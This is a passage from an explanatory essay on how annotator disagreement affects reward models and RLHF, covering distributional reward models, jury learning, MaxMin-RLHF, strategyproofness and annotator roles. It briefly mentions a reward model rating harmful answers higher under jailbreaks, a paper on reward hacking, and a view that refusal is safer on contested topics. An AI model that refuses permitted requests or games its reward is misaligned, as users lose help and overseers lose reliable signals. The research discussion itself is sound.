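| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness almost as well as the first model, but it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The developer could have given the reward model the criterion behind each label. Nobody would have had that information if annotators had instead understood a single instruction in two different ways.

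### Contested pairs in real reward models

The theorem describes an ideal reward model with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues trained real reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's label. They measured each version's decisiveness, which is the average probability it gave to the answer it preferred. A completely undecided model would score 50%.

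| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Agreed tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strongly diverging | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

"Agreed preference" means that no annotator preferred the other answer. On the strongly diverging pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. The models were nearly as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref they were most decisive when the annotators were most divided. Their predictions were closer to 50% when most annotators had called a tie.

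A developer could not reliably find contested pairs by looking for small gaps between these reward models' scores. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, here the probability that a random strongly diverging pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair. Chance would give 0.50. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the one trained on every label scored 0.44. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.48 and 0.49. Larger models also failed to beat chance. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored 0.49 on MultiPref, and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.40.

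The test sets were small, with 127 agreed pairs and 178 diverging ones for MultiPref, so differences of one or two points in the table mean little. Some of the diverging pairs must have had a right answer that one of the four annotators missed, and a reward model should clearly prefer the right answer in those pairs. But errors played a part in only a minority of the disagreements that the researchers coded.

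### Why individual labels didn't solve the problem

In MultiPref, training on every label lowered the reward model's average probability by about 12 points on agreed pairs and 13 on diverging ones. Such training should lower confidence on diverging pairs, where a prediction of 66% may be about right, but 67% is much too low for a pair on which everyone agrees.

One explanation is that the model has individual votes only for the pairs in its training data. For a new pair, it must predict from the text whether people would disagree, and it had only about 10,000 MultiPref pairs to learn this from. If it can't distinguish the pairs people would disagree on from similar-looking ones, it does best by predicting the average level of agreement for all of them.

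The training penalty also provides only a weak signal for learning the difference on close pairs. If annotators divide 60–40 and the model predicts 66%, its average penalty is only 0.008 higher than the roughly 0.67 it would incur by correctly predicting 60%. On a unanimous pair, the penalty is 0.42 for predicting 66% and almost zero for a confident correct prediction, but the model can only get this reduction if it can recognise unanimous pairs.

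The type of disagreement probably makes this harder. Annotators in these datasets often disagreed about length, detail and format. If most people like detailed answers, the reward model will learn to score detail higher, so it will give a very long, detailed answer a much higher score than a very short one. But people who like short answers will disagree most strongly on these same pairs. This could explain why the most divisive MultiPref pairs had some of the largest score gaps.

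Even a reward model that predicted every split perfectly couldn't show what caused the splits. It would learn the same score gap of 0.405 whether annotators firmly disagreed 60–40 or were each torn 60–40. Keeping every vote also keeps labels that, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, may not reflect any preference. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, as the next section explains.

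### Training language models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also examined the answers of trained language models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different answers, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

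The researchers then used DPO to train seven open language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the models' answers. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average.

Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups to test whose ratings mattered. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These effects are small but statistically significant. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity,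 with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

Black and conservative participants gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness than White and liberal participants did, so they may have been looking for something different. GPT-4o-mini judged all the models by its own standard, so the results don't show that White or liberal participants are better at teaching emotional awareness. The researchers would have had to ask Black users to find out whether a model trained on Black participants' ratings suited them better.

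They also trained models on all participants' toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

In this experiment, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The difference between the two methods was 0.084, more than twice the difference between using women's ratings and using men's.

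Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The amount of data is a simpler explanation for some of the results. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 answers, and raters agreed completely on only about 260 of those. A model trained on so few examples would probably improve less, whatever the raters' values were.

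Averaging is the more revealing comparison because it covers the same 1,761 answers as majority voting and did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also hides disagreement. If one person strongly agrees that an answer is toxic and another strongly disagrees, the average is "neutral". Another possible reason majority voting did badly is that the researchers broke ties at random, and ties are common with about three ratings per answer on a five-point scale. That would explain why it did little better than picking one person's rating.

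Lower toxicity also does not necessarily mean fairer treatment of minority views, since a minority that thought the majority too sensitive would want a smaller reduction. The experiment does show that how a developer combines ratings can change a language model's answers, at least on one sensitive topic and in fairly small models, most of which had no prior safety training.

### When people would accept either answer

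A split vote can also come from people who have no objection to either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for such cases in Malaysia. Asked when the country became independent, for example, one person might say 1957, when Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone who would choose 1957 might also accept 1963.

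The researchers based their prompts on Malaysian online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work. Three AI models each answered every prompt. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all the answers or none. After removing faulty prompts and incomplete responses, the researchers were left with 20 participants and 107 prompts.

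On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. A project that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded the others. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted an answer about the language's place in national identity. On 44 prompts, answers tied for most popular, so the winner would have depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

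The 79% figure is close to what random judgements would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The result therefore shows that people found most of the answers acceptable, but it doesn't show that different answers appealed to different cultural groups. Some of the written reasons do describe distinct points of view. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent Malaysia, and they didn't train a reward model.

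Still, as the study points out, a comparison can't record whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose three annotators would accept both answers to a question, but two slightly prefer A. With a forced choice and a majority label, the reward model learns that B is the wrong answer. Keeping all three votes would give a smaller gap between their scores, but the model still couldn't learn that B is acceptable, because two excellent answers or two terrible ones could produce the same gap.

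### From scores to answers

How much an exaggerated gap matters depends on how hard the developer then optimises the language model. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training reaches its optimum, the odds that the language model gives answer A instead of answer B are

(the odds before training) × exp(gap / β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The table compares the gap of 0.405 from training on all the votes with the gap of 3.9 from the majority label:

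| β | Chance of giving A, all votes | Chance of giving A, majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | almost 100% |

When β is 1, keeping all the votes preserves the 60–40 split in the model's answers. When β is 0.1, a common choice, the model nearly always gives the majority's answer, even though the reward model has learned the split perfectly. The same calculation applies to DPO, which also uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

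A developer who optimises this hard should therefore worry more about which answer ranks first than about exaggerated gaps. In the example with three answers, a β of 0.1 would turn B's small lead over A into odds of about 200 to one. The model would nearly always advise users to wait until the father asks, whereas with majority labels it would nearly always advise them to tell him.

There is some evidence that a reward model's quality affects the language model trained with it. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compared several measures of reward models with people's later votes on the language models after DPO. Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer a person preferred, predicted those votes best. But accuracy doesn't depend on how much higher the score is, so it can't show whether a reward model exaggerates the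 majority's support. In the MultiPref experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained on majority labels was correct 66.3% of the time and the one trained on every label 64.8%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the majority-label model, which was more decisive.

None of these studies followed a split vote from the annotators to the language model's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the reward models' scores but didn't train language models on them, while Ali and colleagues trained language models without a separate reward model. Researchers could test the effect directly by training two reward models on the same votes, one with majority labels and one with every label, and then training the same language model against each. They could ask both language models the question about the dying father many times, at several values of β, and count how often each advised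 the user to wait.

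## How can disagreement be kept in the training signal?

A reward model can learn about disagreement only from individual votes, and many projects discard these before training starts. NVIDIA first published HelpSteer2 with only average scores and added the individual scores later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* urges other projects to release annotator-level labels, along with basic facts about the annotators that would let developers correct an unbalanced pool. If 80% of annotators are under 40 but only half of users are, a developer could give each younger annotator's vote a weight of 0.625 and each older annotator's a weight of 2.5. Reweighting may change little, though, because demographics predict preferences poorly.

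Some methods need only the vote count for each pair. Others also need an anonymous ID for each annotator, which HelpSteer2 lacks. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, warns that collecting personal details puts annotators' privacy at risk.

| Method | What the dataset must keep | What the method produces | Who or what settles a split |
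|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward model | Every vote | A range of scores for each answer | The developer |
| Jury learning | Every vote, with annotator IDs and usually personal details | A predicted vote for each annotator | The developer, by picking a jury |
| Group-based rewards | Every vote, with annotator IDs or groups | A score from each group | A fixed rule, such as favouring the worst-off group |
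| Calibrated ensemble | The share of votes for each answer | Several reward models, each with a weight | The developer, the user or chance |

### A range of scores for each answer

In the simplest distributional reward model, each answer's scores form a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how much people's opinions of the answer vary. The probability that a random annotator prefers A to B is

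P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model like this on every annotator's label, including ties and strengths of preference. In their model, the label depends on the difference between two scores, one drawn from each answer's curve. A difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves to bring the predicted share of each label as close as possible to the actual share.

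Suppose answers A and B have the same mean. If the difference between the draws has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will call a tie, while 31% will significantly prefer A and 31% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would score A and B equally in both cases.

The researchers tested whether their models could spot pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. They again used the AUC, here the probability of correctly telling a divisive pair from an agreed one. On MultiPref, the AUC was 0.458 for an ordinary reward model and 0.615 for the bell-curve model. On HelpSteer2, the best model predicted how many annotators would give an answer each of five grades, and raised the AUC from 0.489 to 0.648. The bell-curve model also predicted which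 answer people preferred as well as the ordinary one did (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref).

The new models score only 0.12 and 0.15 above chance, so they would still get more than a third of such comparisons wrong. A cruder signal does almost as well on MultiPref. NVIDIA's Nemotron tended to produce larger score gaps on divisive pairs, so treating a large gap as a sign of disagreement would have raised its AUC from 0.40 to 0.60. But Nemotron is a much larger model, and a developer would have needed the individual votes to discover that larger gaps tended to indicate disagreement.

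Zhang and colleagues used their five-grade model to search for divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. Of the 50 requests the model rated most divisive, 21 involved one answer that complied and another that refused, and eight were unclear. The AI judge always preferred the answer that complied. A developer could look for divisive pairs in training data the same way and treat them differently, although the researchers didn't test this.

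If annotators can only choose A or B, the votes don't reveal how large the standard deviations are. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer solve this problem. One label records whether the answer clears a low bar, such as "acceptable", and the other whether it clears a high bar, such as "excellent". With the bars at 0 and 1,

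σ = 1 / (z_low − z_high) and μ = σ × z_low

where z converts the share of people who say yes into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 63% call it acceptable but 50% still call it excellent, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 3, because more people dislike it.

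Across four datasets with split votes, Fang and colleagues' method predicted preferences better than competing methods and produced better language models. However, their extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the standard deviations partly reflect machine ratings of quality. A project could instead ask its annotators the two questions.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show whether opinions are widely spread or split into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that can predict several peaks, and on HelpSteer2 they did so more often for examples with stronger disagreement. Predicting the amount of disagreement remains difficult. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), predictions bunched in the middle, and models didn't reliably separate moderate from strong disagreement. Models that predicted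 all the ratings often did better than models trained to predict the variance directly, which can overfit noise.

All of these methods preserve mistakes along with sincere disagreement. If everyone prefers Canberra but 10% of annotators click on Sydney by accident, a distributional model will learn that 10% of people prefer Sydney. Small samples also add noise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a vote share as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the population's true share and m is the number of annotators. When the population splits 60–40, the share among four annotators will typically be off by about 24 percentage points, and reducing this to five points would take 96 annotators. The reward model can average out much of the sampling error by learning from many similar pairs, but this won't remove the accidental clicks.

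Predicting disagreement affects the language model only if the developer uses the prediction in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that most methods don't do this, and proposes giving rewards less weight where annotators disagree. For the question about the dying father, this would leave the language model closer to what it tended to say before training. That avoids pushing the model towards the majority's answer, but the model may already have favoured one answer before training.

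### Modelling each annotator

Gordon, Patel and colleagues showed in *Jury Learning* (2022) that a model could predict individual annotators' judgements and let a developer choose whose judgements to use. They worked with 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had scored each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4.

The model works like a film recommendation system, learning one set of numbers for the comment's text, one for each annotator and one for each demographic group. It combines them to predict how a given annotator would score a new comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who match, averages their predicted scores, and repeats this for many juries of the same make-up. The median jury's score is the verdict. The developer can also see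 how often other juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

The average error in predicting one person's score was 0.90 for a standard classifier, 0.81 for a version of the model given only annotators' groups, and 0.61 for the full model. Less than a third of the improvement came from the group information. Among racial groups, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

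Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's implicit jury, and using them changed 14% of classifications. Some of that change came from the model rather than the choice of jurors, because the researchers compared the juries with a standard classifier, and their model predicted the average score better than that classifier even when the annotators stayed the same.

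Many of the annotators had scored only about 20 comments, which is little evidence of a person's views. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful later models use partial pooling, which combines each person's record with data from everyone else. Suppose a model gives an annotator's own record a weight of n/(n + 20), where n is the number of items they have labelled, and gives the remaining weight to the population average. If the average annotator chooses candour 60% of the time but this one never does, the model's estimate of how often this annotator chooses candour would be 48% after five labels, 30% after 20 and 6% after 180. Pooling reduces the effect of random errors, but it also makes dissenters look more like the majority until they have labelled many items.

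Demographic details can partly fill the gap, at the risk of stereotyping. A developer who assigns a jury seat to "a religious woman over 60" learns little about what its occupant thinks, and when a group has few members, the model's predictions for it may be based mostly on data from people outside it. Gordon and colleagues' system does not fill a seat if the dataset has too few matching annotators, and it shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group. Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence on whether demographic details improve predictions. They cite a 2025 study in which models trained with such details seemed to rely more on patterns specific to individual annotators than on patterns shared by a group.

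Annotators' inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict individual choices. Another study in the survey found that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If they had two options and were as unsure about one item as any other, even a perfect model would predict only about 85% of their choices.

### Letting the worst-off group decide

Some methods train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups from the annotators' choices with a version of the EM algorithm. They assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's labels, retrain each reward model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Then they train the language model in steps, and each step improves the score for the group that is currently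 worst off.

Suppose 80% of annotators value candour and 20% value the dying father's peace of mind. A developer is choosing between two policies, or ways for the language model to respond. The first always urges the user to tell him. The second suggests gently finding out how much he wants to know. The groups' reward models give these scores:

| Policy | Candour group (80%) | Peace-of-mind group (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest score |
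|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge the user to tell him | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Find out what he wants | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

A developer who maximises the average would choose the first policy. One who follows the max-min rule would choose the second, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2. Group sizes don't affect this second choice, so it would be the same if the peace-of-mind group were 1% of annotators.

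The result depends on comparing scores between groups, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't justify. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to both of the peace-of-mind group's scores would fit its labels equally well. Its scores would then be 12 and 15, the candour group would have the lower score under both policies, and the rule would choose to urge the user to tell him. The developer therefore has to put the groups on a common scale first, for instance by giving the starting model's answers an average score of zero in every group. A different scale could favour a different group.

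Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators. In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A language model trained with one reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min version wrote positive, short ones. In larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's.

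They then compared the trained language models with the starting model on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences. On one dataset, the model trained with a single reward model on the 10:1 split won 55% of comparisons by the larger group's preferences and 45% by the smaller group's. The max-min model won 58% and 60%, respectively. The smaller group's gain is large, but real annotators are unlikely to fall into two groups as neatly as the ones GPT-4 simulated.

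A small group can still lose out under the max-min rule. The rule ignores a group's size, but a group with few annotators supplies few labels, so its reward model is inaccurate and the language model is trained towards a poor estimate of what the group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the smaller group had to make up about 20% of the annotators to approach parity. Their method learns the features that matter to people from everyone's labels, then learns from each group's labels how much weight that group gives each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20% compared with the original method.

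The rule could also give great influence to a group that doesn't deserve it. If the EM algorithm put careless annotators in their own group, that group's reward model might often have the lowest score, and the language model would then train on noise. Projects using the method should therefore check for carelessness first, preferably by repeating items.

### Annotators who answer strategically

Methods that respond to disagreement can encourage people to exaggerate it. In the example above, the candour group could choose against the second policy in every comparison, even when the alternative was terrible. If this lowered the group's score for that policy from 6 to 1, the policy's lowest score would be 1, and the max-min rule would choose the first policy, which the group prefers.

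Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. They proved that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor another recent method, which maximises average benefit, is strategyproof. With the second method, a single annotator can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care a great deal about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

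Full protection against strategic misreporting can greatly reduce the average benefit. A classic voting theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that, with k annotators, such a method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or a tenth with ten annotators.

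One proposed compromise is to estimate how much each annotator values each feature of an answer and then use the median. Suppose five annotators give candour weights of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The mean and the median are both 5. If the last annotator pretends that their weight is 29, the mean rises to 9, their true weight, but the median stays at 5. If rewards are a simple weighted sum of features and each annotator has labelled a wide enough range of examples, annotators provably gain little by misreporting their preferences (the method is "approximately strategyproof").

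The median can also hide a minority's view. If six annotators give candour a weight of 9 and four give it a weight of 1, the median is 9, just as it would be if all ten had chosen 9. A project therefore has to decide how likely strategic answering is. It is probably more likely when companies or campaigners can volunteer as annotators than when a project pays people who mainly want to please a reviewer.

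### Reward models that divide as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to preserve disagreement without identifying annotators or dividing them into groups. The method trains a small ensemble of reward models and gives each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

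In the earlier example about the father, 55% of annotators ranked the three answers A, B, C and 45% ranked them B, C, A. A single reward model's scores had to be a compromise between the two rankings. Two reward models, one for each ranking, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, would match the vote on every pair.

Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needed depends on how closely the developer wants to match the votes, and doesn't grow with the number of annotators. Finding a perfect ensemble of reward models can be computationally infeasible, so they build an approximate one in steps. They train the first model on the vote shares and the next on the errors that remain, then readjust all the weights.

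They tried this on four datasets, using eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B. In many cases, two to four of them together matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model could, and adding more than about six helped little. The comparison is hard on the single model because it counts only which answer the model ranked first, so on a 60–40 pair the model could predict 100% or 0% but never 60%. An ordinary reward model's predicted probability could match that vote exactly. Halpern and colleagues reply that the ranking largely determines what the language model learns, which is a good approximation when the developer optimises hard.

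The reward models in each ensemble also ranked new answers differently, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had learned distinct preferences. Some of the difference could be random error, since each model was fairly weak.

An ensemble of reward models can match annotators' pairwise votes without recovering the real groups behind them. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. But nobody in the first population puts B first, and nobody in the second puts C first. An ensemble trained on pairs could therefore include a reward model that gives its highest score to an answer nobody would put first. Asking some annotators to rank three or more answers would help distinguish these populations.

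Halpern and colleagues also proved that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and still match the votes fairly well. They intend this as a safeguard against extreme views. But a small group with sincere but unusual values could produce such a reward model, and removing it would have much the same effect as dropping annotators with low reliability.

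### The user still gets one reply

A user who asks about a dying father normally gets one reply, even if the developer has trained several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to produce that reply, all of which start by training a language model on each reward model. The developer can then combine the language models' answers, choose the one that suits the user, or pick one at random in proportion to the reward models' weights.

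Picking at random preserves variety across many users, which is useful for stories or pictures. It is harder to defend for advice, because two people in the same position could get opposite recommendations by chance.

Tailoring an answer to a user requires some knowledge of what they want. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that estimate a user's preferences from a handful of their choices, by placing everyone in a shared space with a few dimensions. This is less likely to stereotype people than guessing from their age or religion, but the user has to make the choices first. Halpern and colleagues worry that tailoring answers too closely could create echo chambers, which is one reason they keep their ensembles small.

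A combined answer could explain why some people would tell the father and others would wait, or it could ask whether he has hinted at what he wants to know. Using an AI judge may discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues found that, for unclear requests, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, but only 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views, though they warn that answers that seem neutral can also be biased. Someone still has to choose which approach to use, and deciding who should choose is separate from deciding how to store the votes.

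### What a project can do cheaply

A project can keep much of the information about disagreement without training a new kind of reward model. It can start by letting annotators call a tie, so that those who like both answers equally don't have to invent a preference. Separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" would also record whether the tied answers were good or bad. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that ties and strengths of preference are also useful in training. Their method had an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref, compared with 0.549 for an earlier bell-curve method that ignored both, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

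Annotators can also pick a reason for each choice from a short list, such as a factual error, an unclear request, style, or a difference in values. If this takes five seconds per label, a project with three labels for each of 1,000 pairs would need about four extra hours of work. The reasons won't always be accurate, because people may not know why they prefer an answer, but they give a reviewer somewhere to start.

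The project can then handle split votes according to their likely cause:

| Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone reports a factual error | Ask a reviewer to check it against a source and correct the label |
| Annotators understood the request differently | Clarify the request and collect new votes, or drop the pair |
| Annotators cite style or values | Keep every vote, and show a sample of these pairs to the same people again |
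| Nobody gives a clear reason | Repeat the pair before treating the split as a real disagreement |

Some projects need a single label for every pair, even contested ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions with it. A preference dataset could do the same by storing the final label with the original votes and the reasons for them. If the project later decided that a label was wrong, it could change it without asking everyone again.

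## Whose judgement should decide?

Developers who keep every annotator's vote still have to decide how much say annotators should have. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely make explicit, and describes three possible roles.

In the role he calls extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They should choose the answer they think the developer would choose, and the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees.

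In the evidence role, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of morphine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. The developer can reject this evidence, but ignoring it would be irrational.

In the authority role, annotators decide on the public's behalf, and the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it thinks they chose badly. No annotator has this authority alone, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions, much as governments set up independent agencies.

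Each role calls for a different kind of project. Coyne says little about reviewers, but their job follows from the role too:

| Role | Whom to select | How to test them | How to combine their labels | What reviewers should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who predict the developer's choices well | Gold questions written by the developer | One label per item, since disagreement is mostly noise | Correct labels the developer would reject |
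| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Questions whose answers someone has established independently | One label per item, perhaps weighted by reliability | Check claims against sources |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample | Repeated items, not agreement with others | The share of people who chose each answer | Check that annotators understood the question |
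| Authority | A random, representative sample | Repeated items, not agreement with others | A fair decision rule, fixed in advance | Make sure everyone follows the procedure, and leave the votes alone |

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has a right answer, so it suits only extension and evidence about facts. When judgements are collected as evidence, a larger sample doesn't give the people in it the authority to decide. For example, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, but it did so to understand public opinion, not to let the public decide.

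### One request, three roles

Suppose a developer has to decide how its model should answer the user whose father is dying. Under extension, the developer needs a view of its own. If it thinks the user should wait until the father asks, it writes that into the instructions, and reviewers correct anyone who chooses the answer that urges the user to tell him. A 6–4 vote would mean the instructions were unclear.

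If the developer wants evidence about facts, it should ask a narrower question, such as whether patients who haven't asked about their prognosis usually want to hear it. Hospice nurses and bereaved relatives would know more about this than most annotators, and reviewers could check their answers against research. The findings might change people's views, but they couldn't establish how much candour matters compared with peace of mind.

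If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, it could ask 1,000 randomly chosen people. Suppose 60% would tell the father. The developer has learned that opinion is divided, and it might train the model to explain both views. If it had instead given those people the authority to decide by majority vote, the same result would oblige it to train the model to recommend telling him.

Coyne thinks the kind of question should usually determine the role. He recommends evidence for factual accuracy and for offensiveness, which depends on a community's standards. For tone, he favours extension, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to people. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, as in the father's case, he thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate.

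Coyne would use authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question of who won has a factual answer but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. A panel might then vote for the model to withhold a fact, so the developer would have to decide beforehand whether to allow that.

Because one answer can raise several kinds of question, Coyne recommends a separate process for each. Nurses could check the medical claims in an answer about the father, the developer could set the tone, and a public panel could vote on candour. Coyne acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much each result counts when they conflict, but replies that developers already make this choice implicitly when they train on a single reward.

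### What goes wrong when roles are mixed

Coyne describes three ways a project can fail by mixing roles. In the first, which he calls self-defeat, one part of the project undermines another. Suppose a developer recruits a representative sample that splits 60–40 between the two camps in the earlier example, then removes anyone who scores below 75% on 50 gold questions that follow the larger camp's answers. If everyone answered sincerely, the sample would end up at roughly 91–9 and would no longer represent the public.

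Coyne finds minor cases of self-defeat in both of the well-documented 2022 projects. InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, yet they asked applicants for which groups they could recognise offensive speech, as if they wanted independent evidence. Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" for themselves but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. The first example may not be a contradiction, because Coyne allows that developers can themselves prefer to follow a community's standards. Researchers who want their model to avoid offending people unlike themselves need annotators who can recognise the offence.

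Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't say which role annotators have, so they choose different ones. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose standard applies. Suppose Mei and Karl would both tell the father, and both believe that the company would prefer to wait. If Mei gives her own opinion and Karl predicts the company's, they will choose opposite answers even though they agree on both questions. Coyne suspects that this partly explains low agreement in preference data. A project could test this by randomly splitting its annotators into two groups and giving each group different instructions.

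Misattribution occurs when a developer publicly misdescribes its process. If a company removed everyone who disagreed with its staff and then said that "the public" had chosen its model's advice, it would seem to share responsibility for that advice while keeping nearly all the control.

Coyne also claims that extension and authority are "flatly inconsistent". If a developer selects annotators for agreeing with it, trains them on its own examples and overrules them when they disagree, the annotators have no independent authority. This argument is convincing when both roles apply to the same decision. Jury learning is a borderline case. Coyne classes it as authority because developers have to say whose views count, but the developer picks the jurors and a model predicts their votes, so the jurors can't make binding decisions.

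Extension and authority can work together when they apply to different decisions. A developer could rule out any answer that recommends a dangerous dose of morphine, then let a public panel choose among the rest. This fits Coyne's view that authority need not be unlimited. Or the panel could write a general rule about candour, and annotators could apply the panel's judgement, rather than the developer's, to thousands of cases. In either arrangement, the panel would have genuine authority only if the developer announced its limits before seeing the votes. If the developer added a limit because it disliked the result, it would be overruling the panel.

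### The case for developer control

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents much of the case for developer control. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, separates hard rules from defaults. Hard rules, which users can't override, mostly forbid help with things like catastrophic or physical harm and breaking the law. Defaults are the model's best guess when nobody has said what they want, and users can change them.

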